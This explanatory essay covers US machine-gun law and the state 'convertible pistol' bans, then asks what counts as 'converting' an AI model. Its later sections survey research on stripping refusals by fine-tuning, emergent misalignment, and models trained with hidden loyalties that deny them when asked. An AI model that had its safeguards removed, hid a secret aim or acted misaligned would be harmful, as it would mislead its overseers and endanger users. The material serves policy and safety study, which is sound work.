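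Federal law classes the switch that converts an ordinary Glock pistol to automatic fire as a machine gun, but not the pistol itself, because the switch is an added part. Adding a part can be as quick as altering an existing one, so the federal classification doesn't closely match how easy a gun is to convert. Some states now restrict the pistol as well.

### How ATF examines a gun

Before selling a gun, a manufacturer can send ATF a sample and receive a classification letter with ATF's opinion of it. York's case shows the risk of not requesting one. ATF also publishes rulings on particular models, which it treats as precedents for similar guns. ATF concedes in its handbook that these rulings do not have the force of law, and that courts will apply them only if the rulings interpret the law correctly. The four rulings from the early 1980s are still in use, and all appear in ATF's *Firearms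 Publications*, a list last updated in December 2025.

In a criminal case, agents send seized guns to ATF's laboratory. ATF's *Report of Technical Examination*, which an examiner signed in February 2023, covers a large collection that belonged to Patrick Adamiak, a Navy sailor in Virginia. The collection included five guns of the models in the 1982 rulings. The examiner worked each one by hand, took it apart, and then fired it loaded with one cartridge, then two, then three, and usually five, to see whether a single pull of the trigger would fire more than one shot. None fired automatically, but the examiner classed all five as machine guns, citing the rulings.

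Gun-rights advocates were indignant. TheGunMag objected that the examiner had produced only semiautomatic fire but still classed the guns as machine guns. That is a fair complaint about ATF's reading of the statute, but if that reading is right, the test firing could not have shown that the guns weren't machine guns. The magazine's claim that the guns were "pre-ban", or made before the cut-off dates, is a better argument. The examiner quoted those dates but recorded no date of manufacture for any of the five guns, though their status depended on it.

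The examiner went further with a non-firing replica of a Sten. Using parts from a real Sten in ATF's collection, he made the replica fire a single cartridge after about five minutes' work. He concluded that it could "readily be converted" to fire and was therefore a firearm under the 1968 Act. He then classed it as a machine gun under the other statute's design clause, because it had the design features of one and nothing in it blocked the use of a real Sten's bolt. It had not fired automatically in the test, and could not take a magazine as he had assembled it.

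The 1934 Act did not cover two Uzis in the same collection, although the Uzi is best known as a submachine gun. Both had their original semiautomatic mechanisms.

ATF's opinion does not bind a jury. Adamiak argued on appeal that a judge should decide whether an object is legally a machine gun, but the Fourth Circuit held in October 2025 that the judge explains the definition and the jury applies it (opinion reprinted in the *Appendix* (2026) to his Supreme Court petition). The charges named a PPSh submachine gun and several grenade and antitank launchers, so the jury's verdict did not rest on the five semiautomatic guns. Adamiak was sentenced to twenty years. President Trump pardoned him in September 2026, according to *President Trump Grants Pardon To Navy Sailor* (CFW, 2026), but the pardon did not alter the rulings. In *Trump Uses Pardons to Right Wrongs in Firearms Cases*, streiff (2026)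 welcomed the pardon but complained that nobody at ATF had been held accountable for the case.

### What the owner must know

Possessing an unregistered machine gun carries up to ten years in prison. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the owner knew of the features that made the gun illegal. Officers had found an AR-15 in Harold Staples's home. Its maker had built in a metal stop to hinder conversion to automatic fire, but someone had removed the stop and fitted M16 parts. The rifle fired automatically when ATF tested it. Staples testified that it had never done so for him and that it barely worked even as a semiautomatic.

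The trial judge told the jury that Staples was guilty if he knew he had a dangerous device of a kind likely to be regulated. The jury convicted him, and he received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The government had relied on an earlier case about hand grenades, whose owners can hardly be surprised that the law restricts them. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that Americans have long owned guns lawfully, so knowing that one has a gun does not alert one to likely regulation in the same way. Justice Stevens, in dissent, would have treated the offence as a public-safety regulation that requires no proof that the defendant knew his gun could fire automatically.

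To be convicted, an owner must know the facts about the weapon but does not have to know the law. The relevant fact in Staples was simply whether the rifle fired automatically. What the owner of a KG-9 must know is less clear. The pistol fires one shot at a time, but ATF considers it a machine gun because of a combination of internal features and the ease of changing one of them. A collector might know all this, but someone who inherited the pistol may know only that it works like any other. The Supreme Court did not have to consider such a gun in Staples, and it left out the words "is designed to shoot" when it quoted the definition of a machine gun.

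### When a machine gun stops being one

The 1934 Act still covers a machine gun that can no longer fire. ATF's handbook describes an "unserviceable" firearm as one that cannot fire and cannot be readily restored, typically because its owner has welded the barrel shut and welded it to the receiver. Transferring one is tax-free, but the registration rules still apply. In *United States v. Ross* (1990), the Seventh Circuit upheld a conviction for an unregistered 1915 French machine gun whose chamber was plugged with weld.

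A machine gun's receiver counts as a machine gun by itself, so the owner must destroy it to take the gun out of the Act. For a short-barrelled shotgun, the owner need only remove and dispose of the barrel. The preferred method in the 2009 handbook is to cut completely through the receiver at specified places with a torch, removing at least a quarter of an inch of metal at each cut. Owners may use a saw if they dispose of certain pieces, and ATF advises them to get its approval first. By 2023 the laboratory listed melting, crushing and shredding as the standard methods and torch cuts as an alternative.

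Adamiak's collection shows how strictly ATF applies this. The examiner classed eight receivers that had been sawn in two as machine guns because the cuts were easy to repair. He gave no classification to part of another receiver, which had three torch cuts. The cuts did not follow ATF's approved pattern, but he did not think anyone could readily repair the piece.

Critics call this approach "once a machine gun, always a machine gun". Bardwell and St. Claire hoped that a 1996 decision by a federal appeals court in Washington would end it, but ATF's 2009 handbook still required the receiver to be destroyed. The approach has one advantage over the test for "readily", which is that an owner who follows the approved cuts knows his legal position without anyone having to estimate how many hours a gunsmith would need.

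### Design and ease together

In the three rulings on complete guns, ATF judged each gun by its design, listing the features it shared with machine guns, and by how little work would make it automatic. Neither factor was enough alone. ATF does not class a standard AR-15 as a machine gun, although added parts can make it automatic, and it did not class the semiautomatic Uzis as machine guns, although they were derived from one.

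ATF did not have to prove that the maker wanted customers to convert the guns. An investigator's report on York mentioned his "reputation" for skirting the rules, but the Tenth Circuit concluded that ATF had based its ruling on the gun's properties, not on York's character.

ATF's laboratory now expects manufacturers to do more than avoid easily altered parts. According to the 2023 report, a semiautomatic version of a machine gun must have features that block unmodified machine gun parts, and it must not be readily convertible into a machine gun. However, someone can still defeat these precautions by later inventing a device that fits the gun as sold.

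## Can a state ban a legal pistol because it is easily converted?

The Glock switch is one such device. It attaches to the back of a Glock pistol and makes it fire automatically, at up to 1,200 rounds a minute by the estimate of Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun-control group. Glock developed the pistol for the Austrian army in the 1980s, and a 22-year-old Venezuelan invented the switch in the late 1990s, according to Courthouse News' *Feds sue California over 'Glock ban'*. Switches spread in the 2020s, some from China and others made with 3D printers. A converted Glock was one of the weapons used in a 2022 mass shooting in Sacramento that killed six people.

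Federal law already treats the conversion switch as a machine gun, but in 2025 and 2026 California, Connecticut and Maryland also passed laws against selling the unconverted pistol, because it takes so little work to make it fire automatically. Federal judges in Connecticut and Maryland have disagreed about whether the Constitution allows such laws.

### A trigger part and a household tool

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1127 in October 2025. Since July 1, 2026, the law has barred licensed dealers from selling a "machinegun-convertible pistol". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 1127* (2025), such a pistol must be semiautomatic and have a cruciform trigger bar, a cross-shaped part that links the trigger to the firing pin. The pistol must also be readily convertible into a machine gun by attaching a switch by hand or with common household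 tools. The definition excludes pistols that need any other engineering, machining or change to the trigger mechanism.

AB 1127 therefore covers a pistol only if it has a certain design feature and is easy to convert. An early draft on LegiPlex, a database of legislation, covered any semiautomatic pistol that someone could turn into a machine gun solely by attaching a device. Legislators later added the references to the trigger bar and household tools, and the word "readily". Connecticut and Maryland copied both requirements, so none of the three states has a rule based only on how easy a pistol is to convert.

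Naming a part makes the law easier to apply, because a dealer can check whether a pistol has a cruciform trigger bar without estimating how long a conversion takes. It also leaves a gap, because all three laws exempt hammer-fired pistols, in which a separate hammer hits the firing pin. If someone invented a switch that fitted one of those pistols just as easily, the pistol would remain legal until the legislature changed the definition.

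The test of ease is also more specific than ATF's eight factors. The states specified in advance which tools count, and California and Maryland also limited how much of the pistol a qualifying conversion may change. But none set a time limit or defined "readily". The lists in Connecticut and Maryland include hacksaws, electric drills and rotary tools, which many households don't own.

Before AB 1127, California's definition of a machine gun already included any weapon that ATF deemed readily convertible to one. But ATF does not class an ordinary Glock as a machine gun, so a state that wanted to restrict Glocks had to write its own test.

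The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Convertible Pistols, Unfinished Frames or Unfinished Lower Receivers* (2026) uses "readily" twice in its definition of a convertible pistol. The definition covers a pistol with a cruciform trigger bar that someone can readily alter, by hand or with a household tool, so that a switch can then readily convert it. This seems to allow some preparatory work on the pistol, whereas California's wording excludes at least any extra machining. Connecticut also amended its penal code so that a convertible pistol counts as a machine gun when its owner has a switch as well, even if the switch is not installed. Federal law has a similar effect through its clause on parts that one person possesses together.

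The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* (2026) closely follows California's definition of a convertible pistol but applies to many more people. It covers anyone who makes, sells, buys or receives one, though current owners may keep theirs and pass them on to close relatives.

| | California | Connecticut | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of sales ban | July 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026, but a judge blocked it | January 1, 2027 |
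| Who must comply | Licensed dealers | Importers, advertisers and sellers, except in private sales between people who are not dealers | Makers, sellers and buyers |
| Older pistols | Dealers may sell stock they acquired before 2026 | Legal to sell if made before October 1, 2026 | No exemption based on date of manufacture |
| Pistol with a plastic piece that blocks a switch | Can still be covered | Exempt, unless someone can readily remove the piece | Covered if someone can readily remove the piece with a household tool |
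| Penalty for a first offence | Fine of up to $1,000 | Class D felony | Up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both |

California's penalties increase for repeat violations. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 27595* sets a maximum fine of $5,000 for a dealer's second violation, and the dealer can also lose its licence. A third violation is a misdemeanour, and the dealer loses its licence automatically. In Connecticut, a first sale can be a felony, but only if the seller acted knowingly.

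### Has Glock's redesign satisfied the states?

The sponsors of these laws wanted manufacturers to change their pistols. In support of AB 1127, California Assembly Democrats (2025) quoted a volunteer with the campaign group Moms Demand Action, who said that companies that won't modify the design can't sell the gun. Everytown's *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California* also says that manufacturers can resume retail sales once a switch no longer converts their pistols, if the pistols meet California's other rules.

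California's other handgun rules could have made a redesign difficult, because a redesigned pistol might have had to meet the requirements for newer models. Dealers may generally sell only handguns on a state roster of tested models, and newer models must have safety features that many older ones lack. According to CalMatters' *AB 1127* (2025), the law waives those requirements for certain older models if the manufacturer changes only the features that made the pistol convertible and submits it to a laboratory before January 1, 2027.

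A manufacturer could mould a piece of polymer into the frame so that a switch cannot reach the trigger bar. Under the definition in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, a piece of polymer at the rear of the frame does not prevent ready conversion. Maryland's bill originally had similar wording, but legislators replaced it with a test of whether someone can readily remove the piece with a household tool. Connecticut exempts a pistol if the piece shields the trigger bar and is not readily removable. The same redesigned Glock could therefore be legal in Connecticut and illegal in California.

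California's rule is simpler to enforce, but it gives a company no reason to strengthen the plastic piece, because even one that nobody could remove without wrecking the pistol would not by itself earn an exemption. Connecticut and Maryland reward a stronger barrier, but someone has to decide what "readily removed" means, which again raises the dispute over hours, tools and skill.

It is unclear whether Glock's recent models, the V series and the sixth generation (Gen 6), satisfy the new laws. News2A's *Maryland Bill to Outlaw Glock Pistols and Clones Goes to Governor's Desk* describes the Maryland law as aimed mainly at the fifth generation and earlier. But the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Motion for Preliminary Injunction in Maryland Glock Ban Case* (2026) describes the cruciform trigger bar as a feature of all Glock handguns, in which case the newer models' legality would depend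 on the rules about barriers. In June 2026, the retailer Target Sports USA (2026) considered it unsettled whether the V series and Gen 6 met Connecticut's exemption, and noted that the state had issued no guidance.

Glock then argued in court that the Connecticut law should not apply to its pistols and that, if it did, the law was unconstitutionally vague, as Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague* reported. The first argument is surprising because the ban is commonly known by Glock's name, but it probably depends on the exemption for shielded trigger bars. Glock also complained that Connecticut officials had given no clear answer when it asked whether certain pistols violated the law, according to Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban*.

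The vagueness claim looks weaker against Connecticut's law than it did against ATF's rule on kits, because Connecticut's definition names the part and gives examples of the tools. The claim is stronger for a pistol with a barrier, since a felony charge could depend on how firmly a piece of plastic is attached. Maryland's law requires the state police to publish a list of banned pistols, so a manufacturer or buyer there should at least be able to look up the model.

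The July 2025 version of California's AB 1127 also required gun companies to take reasonable steps to prevent people from installing and using switches. The state's attorney general, city and county lawyers, and people harmed by a company's conduct could sue in civil court if it failed to do so. A 2005 federal law protects gun companies from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products, but it makes an exception for a company that causes the harm by knowingly breaking a law on the sale or marketing of guns. California's attorney general has argued that federal law allows the state's system of civil liability.

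### Two judges and two results

Challengers sued before the bans took effect. The Second Amendment Foundation sued Maryland in May 2026, as soon as Governor Wes Moore signed the bill (*Bathras v. Moore*). On July 1 the Justice Department (2026) sued California over AB 1127 and the handgun roster. Law360's *Gun Industry Says Conn. Pistol Ban Violates 2nd Amendment* reported that Glock sued Connecticut on the same day as a group that included the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade association.

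The first rulings concerned preliminary injunctions, which suspend a law while a case continues. In deciding whether to grant one, a judge considers, among other things, whether the challengers are likely to win the case. On September 25, Judge Richard Bennett refused to suspend the Maryland law. He announced the decision orally and promised a written opinion, according to *Judge Allows Maryland's Glock Ban to Go Into Effect* (Knighton, 2026). On September 30, Judge Kari Dooley suspended Connecticut's ban hours before it was due to take effect.

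Both judges applied the historical test from *Bruen*. Bennett assumed that the Second Amendment's text covered the sale of these pistols and Dooley held that it did, but they disagreed about the history.

Connecticut relied on two historical parallels: the old "proving" laws, which required makers to test guns before selling them, and the tradition of restricting machine guns. *Federal Judge Halts State's Ban on Glock Sales* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Dooley thought the argument had some merit but was not convinced. The proving laws were meant to ensure that a gun was safe when sold, and nobody disputes that a new Glock is safe in that sense. The danger comes later, when an owner illegally fits a switch. The Texas judge who ruled on ATF's kit rule in August had rejected barrel-testing laws as a parallel for much the same reason.

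Dooley also objected that Connecticut's ban covered only pistols made on or after October 1, 2026. She wrote that the state had not adequately explained why a pistol made on September 30 needed no safety regulation while "the same firearm manufactured 24 hours later" was dangerous enough to restrict (Hutchison, 2026, *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*).

ATF also used a cutoff date for the KG-9 in 1982, as did Congress in the federal machine gun ban of 1986. Such dates protect existing owners, and a rule that starts with new products can still reduce the danger over time. But Connecticut also let dealers keep selling older Glocks indefinitely, which makes it harder for the state to argue that the pistol is too dangerous to sell.

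The point applies less well to Maryland and California. Maryland's ban covers pistols regardless of when they were made. California lets dealers sell stock they acquired before 2026, but that stock will run out. Connecticut treated existing pistols the most leniently of the three states, and that leniency was one of Dooley's reasons for blocking its law.

In a written opinion public by October 6, Bennett found Maryland's ban consistent with a tradition of restricting "excessively dangerous weapons" in response to their lethality and criminal misuse, according to *Federal Judge Keeps Maryland's Glock Ban in Place for Now* (Edwards, 2026). He called pistols that a 3D-printed device can turn into combat weapons a technological advance that the country's founders could not have foreseen. He could also rely on the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, which had upheld the state's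 ban on certain semiautomatic rifles, reasoning that they were far more destructive than self-defence requires.

A precedent on rifles may complicate a state's attempt to restrict Glocks. In a post included in Hutchison's article, the gun-rights lawyer Kostas Moros pointed out that when the Second Circuit, the appeals court for Connecticut, accepted a ban on assault weapons, it named the Glock 17 as one of the alternatives people could still buy.

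Neither ruling is final. After the injunction, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said the state would continue to defend its law, and Edwards expected an appeal to the Second Circuit. In Maryland, Glock filed its own challenge in November (Knighton, 2026, *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban*). It was the third federal suit against Maryland's law, according to Focal News' *Third Lawsuit Challenges Maryland's Ban on 'Machine Gun Convertible' Pistols* (2026), which also quoted the bill's sponsor as confident that the law would survive. By the end of July, the Justice Department had asked for an injunction in California too.

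### The sawn-off shotgun

The Justice Department's complaint against California compares the Glock with a shotgun. The department argues that anyone with a hacksaw can turn a legal shotgun into an illegal sawn-off one in seconds, and that a state can't ban shotguns for that reason. According to Edwards, Dooley had a similar worry: if a state may ban a gun because an owner could illegally modify it, almost any rifle or shotgun could be banned.

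This is a serious problem for a rule based on ease of conversion alone. Connecticut and Maryland both list the hacksaw as a common household tool, so a shotgun would count as easily convertible under their equipment test. Sawing through a barrel also takes no new parts and hardly any skill. The states need another reason to treat the pistol differently, and their laws and arguments contain several.

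Bennett's answer relied on lethality and misuse. A sawn-off shotgun is easier to hide, but it still fires once for each pull of the trigger, while a switch lets a pistol empty its magazine in a second or two. That real difference between the conversions doesn't show that the unconverted Glock is unusually dangerous, because a hammer-fired pistol can fire just as fast and all three states exempt it. Calling the Glock "excessively dangerous" makes sense only if the judge also counts the switch, which is already illegal.

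The exemptions for police make the claim even harder to defend. Another section of FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* shows that California lets dealers sell convertible pistols to individual serving officers, and Maryland extends the exemption to many retired officers. Legislators evidently thought the pistol was acceptable for some buyers and worried about others.

Misuse is a better argument, but it depends on evidence that people convert these pistols often. *New State Firearm Bans!*, from the compliance consultancy Orchid Advisors, says that police agencies have reported a sharp rise in seizures of converted pistols at crime scenes. Knighton, who writes for a gun-rights outlet, replies that there is little evidence that switches are causing more bloodshed. Neither gives a count. Even many seizures would not settle the matter, since someone who commits a shooting with a converted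 Glock might otherwise have used an unconverted one. The states would have to show that automatic fire made the shootings worse.

A third difference is that a manufacturer can design a pistol to resist a switch. Nobody can build a shotgun barrel that resists a saw, so a ban on guns that owners can saw off would end the sale of shotguns. A ban on pistols with an exposed cruciform trigger bar leaves many other pistols on sale, and Glock can change its design. This seems to be the best answer to the shotgun comparison, and it explains why the laws name a part. It is less convincing in California, where the legislature has decided that the plastic barrier is not enough.

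The states also have a practical reason to regulate the pistol. Anyone with a 3D printer can make a switch at home, and the police may not learn of it until somebody fires the gun. Most pistols, by contrast, come from a few companies through licensed dealers, whom the state already inspects. If states can't keep switches out of circulation, restricting the pistols they fit may be the only control that works before a crime. Opponents can answer that this punishes millions of lawful buyers for the crimes of a few, and that Glocks already in private hands will remain convertible for decades.

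The Glock's popularity matters legally as well as politically. The Supreme Court struck down Washington, D.C.'s handgun ban in 2008, and the Justice Department argues that no historical tradition supports banning a weapon in common use. It describes Glock and Glock-style pistols as the most popular handguns in America. On this view, a state cannot justify banning them on the grounds that other pistols are available. Knighton opposes the Maryland law but supposed that Bennett might have given weight to those alternatives when he left the ban in place.

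The Supreme Court may soon decide part of the dispute. In June 2026 it agreed to consider whether state and local bans on semiautomatic rifles violate the Second Amendment, according to the Associated Press' *SCOTUS to consider striking down CT assault weapons ban* (2026). If the Court strikes down those bans, Bennett's opinion will lose much of its support, because it would be odd to protect the rifles but not the country's most common pistol. If the Court upholds them, the states will still have to explain why they can ban a pistol because a switch would turn it into a machine gun, when the unconverted pistol is no deadlier than its legal competitors.

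## What would count as converting an AI model?

The judges who argued over hours and tools agreed that the work had to produce a gun that fires more than one shot for a single function of the trigger. A technician with a few cartridges can test for that at a firing range. Even this definition has been disputed. One defendant, Olofson, pointed to evidence that his gun had jammed after three or four rounds, and argued that a true automatic keeps firing until the shooter releases the trigger or the ammunition runs out. The Seventh Circuit rejected the argument because a few rounds from one pull were enough, according to Marquette Law School's *Seventh Circuit Criminal Case of the Week* (2009).

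AI models have no single equivalent of automatic fire. A legislature that wanted to regulate models by how easily people can convert them would first have to define a converted model.

### Three possible end states

The simplest candidate is a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. It still does what its user asks. A tester can measure the change by sending the model a list of harmful requests and counting how many it answers.

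Another candidate is a model that shows broad misalignment without being asked. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) describes the best-known case, in which researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, which the paper defines as a rise in misaligned behaviour that results from fine-tuning, appears outside the subject of the training data, and does not merely reflect a loss of ability.

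The last candidate is a model with a specific hidden aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) describes 56 models built for auditors to practise on. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and does not admit to it when asked directly.

A model can reach one of these states without the others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, which misbehaved in a few narrow areas but was not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version. Domingues and colleagues found that two of Google's Gemma 3 models refused slightly more often, on average, after fine-tuning that also made them more misaligned, so a test that counted only refusals would not have detected the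 increase in misalignment.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has the chance.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference mathematically. For a capability, the chance of success at a task is

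P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the odds change, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. With a propensity, such as caution about risk, the model does well only if θ falls between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. The formula therefore multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

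where A scales the peak to 1. A reckless financial adviser does badly, and so does one too timid to recommend anything. A legislature can simply put a ceiling on a dangerous capability. Refusal is harder to regulate, because a model that refuses everything is useless.

Automatic fire is a capability of the gun, and the shooter decides whether to use it. Gun law has therefore never needed a concept of propensity.

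Removing a model's refusals exposes an ability that was already there. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, scores a model by multiplying its accuracy on questions about hazardous biology by the share of dangerous requests it answers. A model with 70% accuracy that complies with 10% of the requests would score 0.07. If retraining raised compliance to 90% without changing accuracy, the score would rise to 0.63.

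### Restored or altered?

Removing refusals resembles restoring a disabled machine gun. The developer first builds a model that could answer, then trains it not to, much as someone welded the barrel of Larry Smith's Thompson shut. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a similar pattern in experiments on two chatbots. Fine-tuning on harmful examples removed the guardrails and exposed bad behaviours that the models seemed to have already. The comparison is imperfect, because a model without any refusals may never have existed before. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that raw models, which have had no safety training, already contain some working circuits for refusal.

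Training a model into broad misalignment looks more like altering the KG-9, which had never fired automatically. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues instead that fine-tuning erodes earlier training and lets the raw model's behaviour return. Giordani compared three versions of a Qwen coding model: the raw model, one trained as an assistant, and one made misaligned by training on insecure code. The raw and misaligned versions assigned similarly high probabilities to a sentence about wanting to kill dangerous humans, while the assistant assigned it a much lower one.

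This is suggestive, but a raw model learns to continue text of every kind, including villains' speeches. Assigning a high probability to such a line is different from producing it unprompted for a person who wanted help. The GPT-4o that never had safety training is also a difficulty for Giordani's account, because it had no trained refusals to lose. It had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning may have weakened that.

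Later work points to something in between. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that a Qwen model had a pattern of internal activity linked to reckless speakers before any bad training. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the untouched model raised them as high as 45.4%. The model had already been trained as an assistant, so the origin of the pattern remains open. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) linked similar features to stories about villains and domination in the kind of web text that models first learn from. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably misalign a model, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on them did.

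The models therefore seem to have the ingredients of misalignment before fine-tuning, but the tendency to misbehave is probably new. Nobody has shown that these models once behaved badly as assistants, so they would not meet ATF's test for "restored". They come closer to meeting its test for "designed to shoot", because the retraining works on something the model already has. Judge Moore's broader reading of "restored" could cover both kinds of retraining.

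Training a model to pursue a specific hidden aim is the clearest case of adding something new, much like adding a switch to an ordinary Glock. There is no reason to expect a model to secretly favour one particular government until somebody trains it to.

### The statutory routes applied to models

| Route in the machine gun definition | Closest counterpart for models | Where the mapping fails |
|---|---|---|
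| Shoots automatically | A model that already behaves in the forbidden way | Its behaviour varies from one answer to the next |
| Designed to shoot | A model whose developer built in the behaviour or left it one easy change away | Ease of fine-tuning is an ordinary feature of open-weight models |
| Readily restored | A model whose refusals someone can easily remove | It doesn't cover aims the model never had |
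| Frame or receiver | The weights of a converted model, without the software to run them | The file looks much like that of the original model |
| Single conversion part | A harmful dataset or a small add-on set of weights | Many datasets also have honest uses |
| Combination of conversion parts | A dataset and training software that someone offers as a kit | The same software does ordinary fine-tuning |
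| Parts in one person's possession | Open weights, a harmful dataset and a computer that can train the model | Researchers often have all of these, and others can download what they lack |

The closest equivalent to a switch is an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for a particular model and attached to it. An adapter is easy to copy but useless without that model. Nadaf used three published adapters that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. These might well count as parts made "solely and exclusively" for conversion, although their makers wanted to study misalignment. A legislature that copied the clause would have to decide how to treat adapters made for research.

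Datasets are harder to classify because their effect depends on context. In the original experiment on insecure code, the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Nadaf could not reproduce that difference in a smaller model's written answers, where the educational version did, if anything, slightly worse. An inspector who read only the code would have little idea how it would affect a given model. Flawed code also has legitimate uses, such as teaching software to find security holes, so it probably would not meet the "exclusively" requirement.

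The clause on parts in one person's possession would apply most broadly. In *S.W. Daniel*, the Eleventh Circuit read it to cover a gun that becomes automatic when its owner removes a part, and trained refusals are reasonably comparable to that part. By that reasoning, anyone who downloads a knowledgeable open-weight model with removable safeguards already has a converted model.

### Hard cases

A raw model that never had safeguards has none to remove, so a law against removing them would miss it. Some scientific measures have the same gap. To score a behaviour, Domingues and colleagues compare how often a model shows it before fine-tuning (r) and afterwards (r′), and calculate

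Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A model that misbehaves in 60% of its answers both before and after fine-tuning scores zero. That score is right for studying what fine-tuning does, but using it in law would reward developers for leaving out safeguards altogether. Gun law avoids this problem because a weapon that already fires automatically counts as a machine gun without any conversion. A law on AI models could likewise define misalignment as a fixed level of misbehavior and apply that definition to models as released. The law would then cover some raw models as soon as developers publish them, which many researchers would oppose.

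When customers can fine-tune a closed model only through its developer's service, it is unclear who converts it. The customer supplies the data, but the developer's computers change the weights, and the customer never possesses the result. The clauses on possession therefore apply poorly, and the developer resembles a gunsmith who works to a customer's order. Stanford HAI argued that such services bring the risks of closed models much closer to those of open ones. The developer can screen the data, but in experiments Stanford HAI described, fine-tuning on examples that moderation tools did not flag still weakened the safeguards. A fair test would measure how easy conversion is with the developer's checks running.

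Fine-tuning on harmless data can make some models misaligned. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,000 harmless exchanges about unpopular tastes in subjects such as art and music. By the usual measure, 5.88% of its coherent answers were then misaligned. A company that did this by accident would not know its model was misaligned, and the rule in *Staples* suggests that it should not face criminal punishment. The developer of the original model would be in a weaker position, because a conversion that can happen unintentionally is easy on any definition.

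Such a model may also be easy to change back. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with about 200 harmless examples, so "once a machine gun, always a machine gun" would be a strange rule for models. But it would also be a mistake to assume that such repairs always work. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which similar repairs only hid the misbehaviour, and particular prompts brought it back.

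The remaining case is a model that misbehaves only when someone prompts it to. A user may ask it to play a villain, or fill the prompt with bad examples. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), human raters judged 26.3% of the model's answers to be broadly misaligned when the prompt presented harmful sports advice as demonstrations, but only 1.3% when it presented the same advice as a document. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the next user gets the original model. It also seems to work differently from retraining, as *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that prompting for an evil persona produced a different pattern of behaviour.

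The bump-stock case supports leaving prompted behaviour out of the definition. The Supreme Court excluded guns that need more than a single function of the trigger to fire repeatedly, and a model that misbehaves only when asked to is in a similar position. But a model trained to misbehave whenever it sees a harmless-looking phrase also waits for a prompt, and it would be odd to call that model unconverted. A better test is whether the prompt asks for the harm. Even then, a company could escape the rule, as bump stocks did, by putting instructions to misbehave in front of every conversation.

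### Why misalignment needs a cut-off

Olofson's gun needed to fire only a few rounds from one pull of the trigger to count as automatic. One bad answer isn't enough to show that a model has been converted, because software usually picks a model's words partly at random. The same question may get nine harmless answers and then a malicious one. Testers therefore report a rate, and somebody has to decide what rate counts as conversion.

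The measured misalignment rate depends on how answers are scored. In the usual method, another AI model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Gupta and colleagues rescored the answers of a model that other researchers had trained on a legal dataset. The misalignment rate was 26.87% if an alignment score of exactly 30 did not count as misaligned and 42.00% if it did. Averaging over the scores the judge might have given removed this discrepancy, but switching judges still changed another model's rate from 3.72% to 8.02%.

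The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the questions asked. Nadaf notes that the original researchers found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on a broader set of 48.

Comparisons between models depend less on the choice of cut-off than misalignment rates do. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a kind of training that reduced misalignment. Moving the alignment cut-off from 20 to 40 raised the measured reduction from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points, but the direction was the same in at least 96% of runs. This helps a scientist who wants to know whether a treatment works, but enforcing a statute that bans models above a certain rate requires the rate itself.

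No cut-off is obviously right. A 5% cut-off would include the Llama model with unpopular tastes in art, while even a 20% cut-off would exclude a model that gives malicious advice to one user in six. Models with the same rate can also differ in what they do wrong. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight standard questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed substantially on at least one of eight specific behaviours, most often deception.

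The rate at which a model misbehaves in tests is least useful when the model has a hidden aim. A model with a secret loyalty to one country may answer every general question well, and its measured rate will be close to zero unless the tester happens to ask about that country.

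## How easily can today's models be retrained to misbehave?

A person with little training can remove the refusals of an ordinary open-weight model in a few minutes with a free program. Broad misalignment is harder to predict, because the same training data can make one model misaligned and leave another almost unchanged. Under the eight factors that ATF drew from the machine gun cases, an ordinary open-weight model therefore clearly counts as readily convertible into one that doesn't refuse, but the result for misalignment is mixed.

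### Removing refusals

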